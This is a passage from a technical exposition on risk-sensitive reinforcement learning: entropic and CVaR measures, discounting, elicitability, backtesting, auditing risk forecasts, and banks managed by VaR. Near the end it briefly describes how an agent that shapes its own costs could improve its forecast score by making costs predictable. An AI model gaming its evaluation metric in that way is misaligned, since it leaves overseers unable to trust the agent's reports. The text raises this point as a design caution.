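The paper mainly proposes choosing a risk measure that is easy to estimate. The agent draws a small batch of N next states from the same state and action, then applies a measure such as the maximum to the batch. The expected value of the result is a new coherent one-step risk measure, and each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. With N = 2 and the maximum, landing in gusty air scores 100 × (1 − 0.9²) = 19, so the drone would land at once. The fast route then scores 2 + 0.19 × 19 ≈ 5.6, and the drone still takes the slow route.

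For problems with too many states to list, the method assumes that the risk of every action is a weighted average of d unknown risk measures, with weights that the agent can calculate from known features. Under that assumption, the paper bounds the regret in the nested score. For K runs of H steps and N of at least 2, the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K

The guarantee weakens exponentially as runs get longer. For ten-step runs, replacing the mean with the maximum of two samples raises the regret bound about a hundredfold, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes about 10,000 times as many runs. An equal mixture of the mean and the maximum raises the bound only about elevenfold. According to the paper, which cites a lower bound for the entropic measure, no method can avoid exponential growth in general.

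In a simulated task of assigning eight workers to jobs as they arrived, the risk-averse policy had a 4% lower standard deviation than the risk-neutral one and a 0.7% lower average reward. In an eight-stage task of dividing capital among uncertain options, its standard deviation was 3% lower and its average reward 0.4% lower. Neither task contains a rare disaster. The method requires a simulator that can return to the same state and sample again, which a physical robot usually cannot do.

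### The exponential Bellman equation

The entropic measure gives the same score whether the designer applies it once to the whole run or nests it. Howard and Matheson found the recursion behind this in 1972. It relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(θ(c₁ + c₂ + c₃)) = exp(θc₁) × exp(θc₂) × exp(θc₃)

If a run has already cost 30, the factor exp(30θ) multiplies the expected exponential of every remaining plan. It therefore cannot change which plan is best, and the agent can forget the 30. Let W_t(x) be the lowest achievable expectation of exp(θ × remaining cost). Then

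W_t(x) = min over a of { exp(θc(x, a)) × E[W_{t+1}(X′)] }

Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives the nested Bellman equation with the entropic measure as σ:

V_t(x) = min over a of { c(x, a) + (1/θ) ln E[exp(θV_{t+1}(X′))] }

At θ = 0.02, landing at once in gusty air scores 24.7 and diverting scores 20, so the drone would divert. The fast route then scores 4.4 and the slow route 5, so the drone takes the fast route and diverts if it meets gusts.

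### Why other scores do not work

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which scores of the total return an agent can optimize exactly by working backward. Their agent stores the probability distribution of the remaining return in each state and picks the action whose distribution has the best score. They prove that this procedure finds an optimal policy in every Markov decision process only if the score is the mean, an exponential utility, or a score that ranks policies the same way as one of these. The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and a score that changes continuously with the distribution, as measured by the Wasserstein distance.

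The proof rests on two requirements. One is that the best action in one state must not depend on what could happen in other states, so mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse the agent's preference. CVaR fails this test, because its ranking of policies X and Y reversed when a coin flip could cancel the run. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that any continuous score that passes this test ranks policies by the expected value of some utility function.

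The best action also must not depend on costs already incurred. Suppose an agent minimizes the expected square of its total cost and can choose between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble with equal chances of costs 0 and 5. At the start of a run, the expected squares are 9 for the sure cost and 12.5 for the gamble, so the agent chooses the sure cost. If it has already incurred a cost of 10, the expected squares are 169 and 162.5, so it chooses the gamble. Apart from the mean, only exponential utilities avoid such reversals.

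The theorem does not cover VaR, which is not continuous in the required sense, but Marthe and colleagues note that VaR also fails the first requirement. Nested CVaR is not a counterexample, because it does not depend only on the total's distribution. Methods that track a budget avoid the theorem's restriction by adding the budget to the state. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) find the same division in financial trading. Of the seven kinds of preference they list, only the mean and the entropic measure let the agent plan without including its profit so far in the state.

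### Discounting weakens the agent's caution

Many agents multiply a cost that arises after t steps by γᵗ. Everything that can still happen at step t then enters the exponential with that factor, so the agent plans as if its risk aversion were

θ_t = θγᵗ

The agent can still work backward, but with a different parameter at each step. Marthe and colleagues note that the best policy is then no longer stationary, meaning the best action in a state depends on when the agent reaches it.

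In the earlier choice between policy A, which always costs 10, and policy B, which has a one-in-a-hundred chance of costing 500, an entropic agent picks A when its risk aversion is above about 0.0022. With θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent picks A at the start of a run but plans to pick B if the choice arises after about 150 steps, even though the disaster would do just as much damage then.

One reason for discounting is that the run may end at any time. Shrinking later costs accounts for this if the agent minimizes average cost, but not if it is risk-averse. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 500 after 150 steps shrinks to a sure cost of about 111. If the run instead has a 1% chance of ending at each step, the agent has a 22% chance of incurring the full 500. The means are equal, but at θ = 0.01 the entropic score is about 111 for the sure cost and about 352 for the random one. A designer who uses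 discounting to represent random endings should therefore model the endings directly.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that the drift toward risk neutrality occurs for a broad class of smooth utilities when rewards are bounded. They also bound the loss from following the risk-averse policy for T steps and a risk-neutral one afterward. For the entropic measure it is at most

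θ × Δ² × D² / 8

where Δ is the range of the reward per step and D is the sum of the discount weights from step T on. With θ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a range of 1, the bound falls below 1 after about 126 steps. With a range of 500, which allows for a disaster, this takes about 744 steps. CVaR behaves differently, because once an agent is far enough under its budget, no later discounted cost can exceed it, and the agent becomes indifferent between all its actions.

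Moghimi and colleagues also allow other discount weights, including the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. In a small grid world, their agent chooses one of six targets. Nearby targets give a reward of 40 or 70 half the time and nothing otherwise, while more distant ones are safer. Each combination of three levels of risk aversion and two kinds of discounting leads the agent to a different target. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one. A designer therefore can't set the discount without considering the risk measure.

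Policies for hyperbolic discounting must also depend on elapsed time. Across 50 Atari games, a version of the agent that accounted for elapsed time outperformed a stationary version in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. The comparison used three training runs per game and measured game performance, not the frequency of rare losses.

### Keeping the risk aversion constant

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, use an equation that Porteus studied in 1975, which has the same θ at every step:

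V(x) = min over a of { c(x, a) + (γ/θ) ln E[exp(θV(X′))] }

The resulting policy is stationary. Thoppe and colleagues develop two learning algorithms for it and prove that both converge to the solution. One algorithm uses a separate, faster-moving average to estimate the expectation inside the logarithm. The other learns the exponentials directly, so each observed transition provides an unbiased sample.

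In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state where it receives −10 at every step. With γ = 0.9, being trapped gives a total discounted reward of −100. An agent that maximizes average reward takes the risky action. At θ = 0.1, the risky action scores the same as a certain reward of −47.6, so the agent takes the safe one.

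Thoppe and colleagues also state that their policy is the best stationary one for the exponential utility of the discounted total. The choice between A and B is a counterexample if the agent must first pass through 200 other states. With θ = 0.01, the equation selects A, but B is better under the exponential utility of the discounted total, because discounting has reduced the effective risk aversion to about 0.0013. The algorithms therefore optimize a nested measure of discounted cost. This may be an advantage for safety, because the agent is as cautious at step 200 as at the start.

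### Overflow and the choice of θ

Exponentials can become too large for a computer to store. In the trap example, the algorithm that learns exponentials assigns the trapped state a value of about 67,000. With γ = 0.99, the value would be about 10⁴⁴, too large for standard 32-bit numbers. With γ = 0.999, it would exceed the range of 64-bit numbers too.

When the probabilities are known, the designer can avoid overflow by subtracting the highest next-state score M before taking exponentials:

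(1/θ) ln E[exp(θV)] = M + (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ(V − M))]

No exponent on the right is above zero, so the exponentials can't overflow. But an agent that learns from samples still has a statistical problem, because in the same example a transition into the trap produces a sample about 22,000 times as large as an ordinary one. The estimate is far too low until the agent first falls into the trap, and then it jumps.

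The designer still has to choose θ. In the trap example, the agent switches to the safe action at θ ≈ 0.002, nearly fifty times lower than the value Thoppe and colleagues used.

### Using entropic policies to pursue other goals

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that lets the designer avoid choosing θ in advance. It finds the best entropic policy for every θ in a range, then evaluates each policy on the measure the designer cares about. This is feasible because the best policy changes at only finitely many values of θ. The gap between the best and second-best actions shows how far θ can move before any choice could change, so the algorithm can skip the values in between.

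For the drone, there are only three policies to evaluate:

| Range of θ | Policy | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 20% | Chance of cost above 4 | Chance of cost above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.015 | Fast route, land in gusts | 3 | 7 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.015 to 0.044 | Fast route, divert in gusts | 4 | 12 | 10% | 0% |
| Above 0.044 | Slow route | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0% |

A designer who minimizes CVaR at 20% picks the slow route. One who minimizes the chance of a cost above 4 picks the fast route with an immediate landing. One who minimizes the mean cost, while allowing no chance of a cost above 50, picks the fast route with a diversion.

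Marthe and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock over ten periods. They compared it with a risk-neutral policy and with policies that nested the risk measure being tested. When that measure was the chance of a low profit, they also compared the method with the best policy that tracks accumulated profit. The thresholds in the table are fractions of the highest achievable average profit.

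| Method | Profit below a quarter | Profit below half | Average profit in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entropic policy | 0.0013% | 0.33% | 32.5 |
| Risk-neutral policy | 0.011% | 0.57% | 31.5 |
| Nested measure | 0.15% | 100% | 30.0 |
| Tracking accumulated profit | 0.00006% | 0.08% | – |

The nested policies did worse than the policy that ignored risk, even on the measures they were supposed to approximate. This is direct evidence, though from one small task, against using a nested measure in place of a static one to save computation. The entropic policies improved on the risk-neutral one in every column, but they were still 20 times more likely to fall below a quarter of the best average than the policy that tracked accumulated profit. When the total from a single run can vary widely, a designer who cares about the far tail has good reason to track that total, even though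 doing so enlarges the state. The method also requires a known model, so it does not yet apply to an agent that is still learning how its environment works.

### Static and dynamic agents on the same trading task

In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) compare static and nested CVaR on a much longer task. Their agent has sold a one-year option on a basket of four bank stocks. If the basket is worth more than the agreed price at the end of the year, the agent must pay the difference. To offset this risk, it trades the four stocks daily for 252 days. Zhang and Godin simulate prices with changing volatility and correlations, using a model they fitted to ten years of daily returns.

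The static version of the agent minimizes the CVaR of the total loss, and the dynamic version minimizes a nested CVaR. Zhang and Godin use tail levels of 7.5%, 5%, 2.5% and 1%. In the dynamic version, a policy network chooses the trades, and other networks estimate the VaR and CVaR of the remaining cost each day. Training these networks with scoring functions avoids simulating samples within samples.

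The scores accumulate as the calculation moves back through the year, which makes training harder. Zhang and Godin therefore divide the year into blocks, train the last block first, and subtract a constant from the scores before moving to the block before it. Translation invariance guarantees that the subtraction doesn't change the best trades. In their tests, training without the subtraction was unstable or diverged.

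The static agent was better at limiting the loss at the end of the full year, which it had been trained to do. The dynamic agent had consistently lower risk over shorter horizons. Its risk fell steadily as the time to maturity shortened, while the static agent's risk rose. Zhang and Godin take this as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives for hedging. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a static measure suits an owner who will hold the position for the whole period, while a dynamic one suits an owner who may have to value it or hand it over partway through.

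A robot's designer faces a similar choice if an operator may take over mid-mission. Trading is a useful test of the algorithms because it involves hundreds of decisions, money measures the cost exactly, and a simulator can produce as many training runs as necessary. The comparison shows that engineers can train an agent on a nested measure over long runs, and that the choice between static and nested CVaR affects when the agent is exposed to risk.

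A trading simulation cannot show how often either kind of agent would injure someone. A gain on one day can make up for a trading loss on another, but a crash can end the run. Hedging models like the one Cherrat and colleagues use also assume that the agent's trades do not move prices, whereas a robot changes its surroundings with every action. Ten years of daily returns give a trading simulator thousands of observations to fit, but the designer of a new robot may have no record of its worst failure.

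## Elicitability: whether the agent's risk estimate can be checked

An agent that minimizes a risk measure relies on an estimate of it, which may be wrong. If the agent reports a CVaR of 120 for its next run and the run incurs no loss, the report may still be correct, because CVaR describes a whole distribution and a run gives only one outcome. Elicitability is the property that lets an outsider grade such reports against outcomes.

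### Scoring functions

A scoring function S(x, z) assigns a penalty to the forecast x when the realized cost is z. It is consistent for a risk measure if the measure's true value minimizes the expected penalty for every distribution of the cost, and strictly consistent if no other forecast also minimizes it. A measure is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that anyone who requests forecasts of a particular measure must grade them with a scoring function that is consistent for it.

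The mean is elicitable because of squared error, (x − z)². Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, gives a short proof, which for a single cost amounts to

E[(x − Z)²] = Var(Z) + (x − E[Z])²

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when x is the mean. Policy B, for example, costs 50 in 2% of runs, 500 in 1% and nothing otherwise, so its mean cost is 6. A forecast of 6 has an expected penalty of 2,514, and a forecast of 10 has an expected penalty of 2,530.

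For VaR the usual score is the pinball loss:

S(x, z) = (1 − α) max(z − x, 0) + α max(x − z, 0)

At α = 5%, each unit by which the forecast is too low is penalized 19 times as much as a unit by which it is too high. The VaR is the forecast with the lowest expected penalty, for the same reason that it is the best threshold in the minimization formula for CVaR. For B, the expected penalty is 5.7 for a forecast of 0 and 6.7 for a forecast of 50. At α = 3%, where B's quantile is not unique, every forecast from 0 to 50 has the same expected penalty. VaR is therefore elicitable only among distributions where the quantile is unique.

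A scoring function can be used to compare forecasters. Each forecaster states a number before every run, and the one with the lower average penalty ranks higher. The forecasts can change from run to run, which matters for a robot that never meets the same conditions twice. An unsuitable scoring function can rank the worse forecaster higher. Under absolute error, the correct forecast of B's mean has an expected penalty of 11.6, while a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of 6, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and B's median is 0.

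The other use is training a neural network to make forecasts from the agent's state. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty on observed costs. With squared error, the network learns the mean cost in each state, and with pinball loss it learns the VaR. It needs only one observed cost per visit to a state because it generalizes across similar states.

### Why CVaR fails on its own

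Suppose the forecast t has the lowest expected penalty under two distributions, and a hidden coin flip decides which of them produces the cost. Any forecast's expected penalty is then the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions, so t, which minimizes both, also minimizes the average. An elicitable measure that equals t for both distributions must therefore equal t for their mixture. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, attributes this requirement to Osband (1985).

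CVaR over the worst half of outcomes fails the test. A sure cost of 1 has a CVaR of 1. A cost of 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise 0, also has a CVaR of 1, because its worst half consists of equal parts of 2 and 0. An equal mixture of the two costs 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. Its worst half contains all of the 2s and three-quarters of the 1s, so its CVaR is

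(1/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 1) / (1/2) = 1.25

An elicitable measure would have to give 1. No scoring function, however elaborate, can therefore be strictly consistent for CVaR alone.

Sequential consistency, discussed under time consistency, implies the same condition. Ziegel notes that Weber had already found that CVaR violates this condition.

Ziegel proves that no spectral risk measure except the mean is elicitable. The worst case needs a separate argument, because it passes the mixture test. Suppose it had a scoring function. If the cost is 500 with a tiny probability p and otherwise 0, the forecast 500 must score better on average than the forecast 0. This holds however small p is, so in the limit, where the cost is certainly 0, the forecast 500 must still score at least as well as 0. But the worst case is then 0, so the forecast 0 must score strictly better, which is a contradiction.

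### Forecasting VaR and CVaR together

Fissler and Ziegel found a way around the problem in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), where they proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. The forecaster states two numbers, v for the VaR and c for the CVaR, and one score grades both. For costs that are never negative, and a positive CVaR, one such score is

S(v, c, z) = ln c + (1/c) [ v + (1/α) max(z − v, 0) ]

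The expected value of the bracket is the quantity minimized in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so for any c the best v is the VaR. With that v, the expected value of the bracket is the CVaR. This leaves ln c + CVaR/c, which is smallest when c equals the CVaR.

The counterexample from the mixture test does not apply here. At α = 50%, the sure cost has a VaR of 1 and the gamble has a VaR of 0, so their correct pairs of forecasts differ and the test does not constrain the mixture.

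A joint score evaluates the VaR and CVaR forecasts together, so a good VaR forecast can make up for a poor CVaR forecast. For policy B at 5%, the correct (VaR, CVaR) pair of (0, 120) has an expected penalty of 5.79, compared with 5.90 for (0, 200) and 5.95 for (50, 120). The forecast of (50, 120) ranks below (0, 200) even though its CVaR is correct. A designer who cares only about CVaR should therefore give all the forecasters the same VaR estimate before comparing them.

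The pairing also works for weighted averages of CVaR at finitely many tail levels, but the forecaster must also state the VaR at each level.

### Expectiles and the entropic measure

A designer who wants one number that is both coherent and elicitable has to use an expectile. Ziegel proves that expectiles are the only law-invariant coherent measures that are elicitable, and Bellini and Bignozzi reached the same conclusion in 2015 with a slightly stricter definition of elicitability. In the cost convention, an expectile is coherent when τ is at least 1/2. Its scoring function is a lopsided squared error:

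S(x, z) = τ max(z − x, 0)² + (1 − τ) max(x − z, 0)²

Expectiles are not comonotone additive, so they can show a diversification benefit where none exists. Suppose fog disables a robot's main sensor in 20% of runs, and in 4% of all runs the fog is thick enough to disable the backup as well. Each failure adds a loss of 100. At τ = 0.95, the main sensor's loss scores 82.6 and the backup's 44.2, but their combined loss scores 99.1 rather than 126.8. CVaR at 5% gives 100 and 80 separately and 180 together. Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms for robots include comonotone additivity, so a designer who accepts all six and also requires elicitability can use only the mean, given the continuity condition in Kusuoka's theorem.

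Expectiles are also harder to explain than CVaR. A formula in Kuzmenko, Malandii and Uryasev (2023), in *Expectile Risk Quadrangle and Applications*, shows what an expectile means in terms of CVaR. It is the highest value, over all tail levels α, of a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR:

e = max over α of [ K E[Z] + α CVaR_α(Z) ] / (K + α), with K = (1 − τ)/(2τ − 1)

For B at τ = 0.95, the maximum occurs at α = 1%, and the expectile of 81 is a weighted average of the mean (about 85%) and CVaR (about 15%). For a machine that costs 100 with probability 4%, the maximum occurs at α = 4%, and the weights are 58% and 42%. The tail level thus depends on the policy, so a designer who sets τ does not know which one the agent will use.

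The entropic measure is elicitable without being coherent. Brehmer notes that the expectation of exp(Z) is elicitable, like that of any other transformed cost with a finite mean. Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ is a one-to-one transformation, and *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) restates Gneiting's result that such transformations preserve elicitability. One suitable score is

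S(x, z) = exp(θ(z − x)) − θ(z − x) − 1

At θ = 0.01, the penalty is 16.1 for a forecast that is 300 too low and 2.05 for one that is 300 too high.

| Measure | Elicitable alone? | Scoring function or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | yes | squared error |
| VaR | yes, if the quantile is unique | pinball loss |
| Expectile | yes | squared error with weights τ and 1 − τ |
| Entropic | yes | the exponential score above |
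| CVaR | no | fails the mixture test, but elicitable together with VaR |
| Mean-variance | no | mixing costs with different means adds variance, but elicitable together with the mean |
| EVaR | no | coherent and law invariant, but not an expectile |
| Worst case | no | passes the mixture test but has no strictly consistent score |

### The dispute over backtesting

A backtest compares past risk forecasts with what actually happened. When Gneiting's result appeared in a journal in 2011, banking supervisors were considering a move from VaR to expected shortfall, the financial name for CVaR. Many readers concluded that nobody could backtest expected shortfall and that the supervisors were making a mistake.

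Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, call this conclusion wrong. They propose three backtests that assume no particular model of the losses, and report that these detect bad forecasts more reliably than the supervisors' standard VaR test. They argue that elicitability matters for selecting models, not for testing one, and is almost irrelevant to choosing a regulatory standard.

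The two sides were answering different questions. A test checks whether one forecaster's numbers are compatible with the outcomes, while a score shows which of two forecasters did better. Ziegel had already accepted that expected shortfall can be tested under fixed assumptions about the model, but she objected to ranking two methods by their test results.

The minimization formula for CVaR gives a simple test. If v and c are correct, the average of

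v + (1/α) max(Z − v, 0) − c

is zero in expectation, and a clearly positive average indicates that the agent understates its risk. The test also needs a VaR forecast, but an error in v does limited damage. For B, replacing the correct v = 0 with 10 raises the expected value of the first two terms from 120 to only 124. The error can never lower it, because the VaR is where the formula reaches its minimum. In later work Acerbi and Székely describe tests with these features, in which the auxiliary forecast has a small effect and a bias of known direction.

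Such a test can pass a forecaster who should rank last. Suppose one forecaster gives B a CVaR of 120 before every run, while another alternates between 20 and 220. Both give the right VaR, and their CVaR forecasts both average 120, so both pass. The joint score gives the first an expected penalty of 5.79 and the second 7.47. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting use joint scores in this way in *Expected shortfall is jointly elicitable with value-at-risk* and call the procedure a comparative backtest.

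Acerbi and Székely are right that CVaR's lack of elicitability is no reason to reject it as a standard, and the joint score answers most of the remaining objection. But comparing forecasts matters more for a learning agent than for a bank supervisor, because training consists of comparing one version of a network with another.

### Training a critic without nested simulation

An actor-critic algorithm trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much risk lies ahead in each state. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic for nested CVaR with the joint score for VaR and CVaR. They do this to avoid nested simulation, the computationally intensive sampling within samples discussed earlier.

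Their critic has two networks. One outputs the VaR of the next cost plus the estimated risk from the next state onward. The other outputs the difference between CVaR and VaR, and its final layer allows only non-negative values, so the CVaR estimate cannot fall below the VaR estimate. After each observed transition, the joint score compares both outputs with the realized cost plus the critic's estimate for the next state, which comes from an older copy of the networks so that the target doesn't move at every update. The actor then uses the VaR estimate to identify transitions in the tail and makes the actions that led to them less likely.

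Coache and colleagues prove that large enough networks can approximate the nested score as closely as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such networks. They also caution that the estimate at each step depends heavily on the estimates at later steps, so the critic may need more training when runs are long.

In Coache and colleagues' first experiment, the agent made five trades in an asset whose price tends to return to 1. It learned nearly the same policy as an agent trained with nested simulation, in about 5 hours instead of 9. They say the comparison is not exhaustive, since the times also depend on the code and the number of simulated transitions. The policies differed at extreme prices, probably because few training runs reached them. This difference is worrying for a safety-critical agent, because its accidents are likely to begin in rarely visited states.

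In the second experiment, the agent divided its wealth among three assets at twelve points in a year. More risk-averse agents moved toward the least volatile asset. Coache and colleagues trained policies at four tail levels, then estimated every policy's nested CVaR at each level. The policy trained for a given level always had the lowest estimate at that level. At the 10% level, the policy trained at 10% scored 0.27, and the one trained at 99%, which is almost risk-neutral, scored 0.64. The scores are network estimates, so the comparison is more a consistency check than an independent test.

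The actions available to an agent limit how much a risk measure can reduce its large losses. In a variant where prices return to a trend, the agent had to keep all its wealth in risky assets, and raising its risk aversion did little to reduce these losses. They shrank once Coache and colleagues added a risk-free asset.

An elicitable one-step measure, such as an expectile or the entropic measure, would simplify the critic to a single network trained with a single score. Coache and colleagues mention earlier algorithms of this kind for expectiles and other shortfall measures.

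### When the risk is the lowest achievable penalty

Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, use scores differently. An elicitable measure is the forecast with the lowest expected penalty. Their risk measures are instead built from the lowest expected penalty itself:

ρ(Z) = min over v of h( E[f(Z, v)], v )

Here f is convex in v, and h increases with its first argument. Under the pinball loss, the best forecast for B at 5% is the VaR of 0, and the lowest expected penalty is 5.7, which is α times the gap between the CVaR of 120 and the mean of 6. The loss therefore elicits VaR, and its minimum can be used with the mean to compute CVaR. Variance is likewise the lowest expected squared error. The family also includes the mean-variance and entropic measures, and EVaR when costs are never negative. Some of these are not elicitable,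 so belonging to the family does not make a measure checkable in Gneiting's sense.

The agent minimizes the static risk of the whole run. Its state includes the cost so far, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, and its networks also take v as an input. Training alternates between improving the policy for values of v near the current best guess and updating that guess. For CVaR, the new guess is the VaR of the simulated total costs. Han and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best policy under conditions that a designer may find hard to verify.

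They tested the method on a trading task much like the first one above, with 300,000 new simulated runs for each agent. Negative costs are profits.

| Objective in training | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 20% | CVaR, α = 40% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.524 | 0.253 | 0.086 | 0.523 |
| Static CVaR, 20% | −0.261 | 0.215 | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| Static CVaR, 40% | −0.395 | 0.225 | 0.079 | 0.301 |
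| Nested CVaR, 20% | −0.256 | 0.251 | 0.129 | 0.335 |
| Nested CVaR, 40% | −0.422 | 0.224 | 0.101 | 0.463 |
| Variance | 0.094 | 0.331 | 0.232 | 0.030 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 1 | −0.272 | 0.246 | 0.081 | 0.122 |

Each static CVaR agent had the lowest CVaR at its own level. The agent that minimized nested CVaR at 20% gave up half of the average profit and ended with almost the same static CVaR at 20% as the agent that ignored risk. The agent that minimized variance lost money on average and had the worst tail, because its objective did not penalize steady losses. Some of the gaps are small, such as 0.079 against 0.081, and could change with another training run. The nested agents were also optimizing a different measure from the one in the table.

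### What an auditor could verify

An outside auditor who has only a log of incidents for judging an agent's risk estimate also needs to know the total number of runs, because the log leaves out uneventful ones.

For VaR, the auditor only has to count the runs whose cost exceeded the forecast. For CVaR, the log must also record how large each of those costs was. This adds little to the log, and Acerbi and Székely say that one of their tests needs no more stored data than an ordinary VaR backtest. An expectile also requires the average cost of all runs, because it weighs good outcomes against bad ones. The entropic measure depends on every run's cost, although the auditor can bound the contribution of small costs.

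The minimization formula also helps when the log omits small costs. For any threshold s that the auditor fixes in advance, the average of s + (1/α) max(Z − s, 0) is an estimate of CVaR that is never too low in expectation. If the log for policy B omits costs of 50 or less, the auditor can set s = 50. The formula then gives 140 on average, which is cautious but not far from the true CVaR of 120.

A nested CVaR is much harder to audit, because total costs do not determine it. The auditor would need the state, cost and risk estimate at every step. They could check the estimates for the last step against real costs, then check each earlier step against the estimates already verified.

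Even a suitable log may contain too few runs. Suppose the agent follows policy B but claims a CVaR of 20 at the 5% level, as 100 typical runs without a disaster would suggest. If the claim were true, a disaster costing 500 could occur in at most 0.2% of runs. The chance of at least one disaster in 100 runs would then be up to 18%, too high to refute the claim, while the chance of at least two would be below 2%. An auditor who rejects the claim after two disasters would reject this false claim in only 26% of 100-run logs. With 1,000 runs, the auditor can set the threshold at six disasters and reject the claim 93% of the time.

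Comparing forecasters has the same limitation. If a second forecaster correctly says 120, and both give the right VaR, the one who falsely says 20 still gets the better joint score in about 35% of logs with 100 runs. Strict consistency guarantees only that the correct forecast scores better on average.

Ziegel suggests grading the whole forecast distribution instead of one number taken from it, using scores that can emphasize the tail. This suits agents that already learn distributions of future cost. An auditor could then examine a claim about any risk measure with the same log, but would need the cost of every run. The method also adds no information about disasters that have not yet happened.

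The log must also be accurate and complete. If operators report only half of B's disasters, the estimated CVaR falls from 120 to 70 on average, and no scoring function can reveal the omission.

A strictly consistent score gives a forecaster who only observes costs a reason to report honestly, but an agent that influences its own costs can also improve its score by making them easier to predict. Under squared error, an agent whose actions always cost 400 and who forecasts 400 has a penalty of zero, while an agent that follows policy B has an expected penalty of 2,514 even if it forecasts honestly. The designer should therefore use the score to train the critic but exclude it from the reward that shapes the agent's actions.

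## What happened when banks managed by a risk measure

Traders, like learning agents, can change their behavior to suit the measure used to judge them. Banks have managed by risk measures since the 1990s, and some of their worst losses came from positions that looked acceptable on the measure in use.

### How VaR became the standard

In 1994 JPMorgan published RiskMetrics, a method for calculating VaR, along with the market data other firms needed to apply it. Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* attributes VaR's popularity partly to its simplicity, since it sums up a portfolio's risk in one easily understood figure. Banks soon used VaR to limit their traders as well as to describe their risks.

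Regulators encouraged this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes capital standards that national authorities adopt. In 1996 it allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, and large US banks could do so from January 1998.

The rules used a tail level of 1%, a ten-day horizon and at least a year of past data. A bank could multiply its one-day VaR by √10 to get the ten-day figure. Its basic capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and at least three times the average VaR over the last 60 business days. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million had a ten-day VaR of about $32 million and needed about $95 million of capital.

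Supervisors checked the model by counting the days on which the loss exceeded the one-day VaR, regardless of how large the loss was. A correct model produces about 2.5 such days in a year of 250 trading days. Five or more raised the multiplier above three, and ten or more raised it to four.

### Losses pushed past the threshold

A trader who sells insurance against a market crash collects a small premium most of the time and occasionally takes a large loss. Suppose this strategy earns 3 with probability 0.96 and loses 50 with probability 0.04. Its average is a gain of 0.88. Its VaR at 5% is a gain of 3, because the probability of a loss is below 5%, but its CVaR is a loss of 39.4. If the possible loss grows to 500, the VaR is still a gain of 3, while the average becomes a loss of about 17 and the CVaR a loss of about 399.

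Basak and Shapiro's 2001 article shows that a VaR limit gives even a risk-averse investor a reason to move losses into the far tail. Their investor maximizes the expected utility of wealth at the end of a period, under the constraint that wealth may fall below a floor with probability at most α. The investor can trade continuously and in effect buy separate insurance against every possible state of the market. Insurance that pays out in a crash costs the most per unit of probability.

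The cheapest way to obey the rule is to insure the moderately bad states up to the floor and leave the worst states, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. The investor pays for this insurance by accepting less wealth in all other states, including the worst ones, and so ends up poorer in a crash than an investor with no limit.

Basak and Shapiro compare this rule with a limit on the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, valued at the market price of insuring it. The table applies their solutions to the settings of their main numerical example, in which the investor starts with 100, the floor is 90, α is 1%, and the alternative rule caps the value of the expected shortfall at 1.

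| Rule | Chance of ending below 90 | VaR of the loss, α = 1% | CVaR of the loss, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28% | 55 | 60 |
| VaR limit | 1% | 10 | 65 |
| Limit on expected shortfall below 90 | 3% | 26 | 35 |

The VaR limit cuts the reported risk from 55 to 10, but the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes rises from 60 to 65. The expected shortfall limit allows more frequent losses but nearly halves that average. In good markets, each limit costs the investor about 11% of final wealth.

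When the market has fallen far enough to threaten the floor, the investor with a VaR limit may put a larger share of wealth in stocks than an investor with no limit, hoping for a recovery that brings wealth back to 90. Halfway through the year in this example, that share can reach about 1.75 times the share held by the investor with no limit. The investor with a limit on expected shortfall never holds a larger share than the investor with no limit, because each further unit of loss counts against the limit.

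Even in this model, the VaR limit does some good by making moderate losses much rarer, which reduces the value of the expected shortfall below 90 from 8.6 to 1.4. The harm is in the largest losses, which matter most to a regulator worried about bankruptcy and to the designer of a machine that can injure people.

The result also depends on the investor being able to choose which states to insure. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds price jumps that are too sudden for an investor to trade during them. It finds that these jumps push the investor toward full insurance, which reduces the problem. But an investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the VaR limit. Basak and Shapiro offer their model as one possible explanation for the large losses of banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they do not test it on any firm's trades.

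### A new model that halved the reported risk

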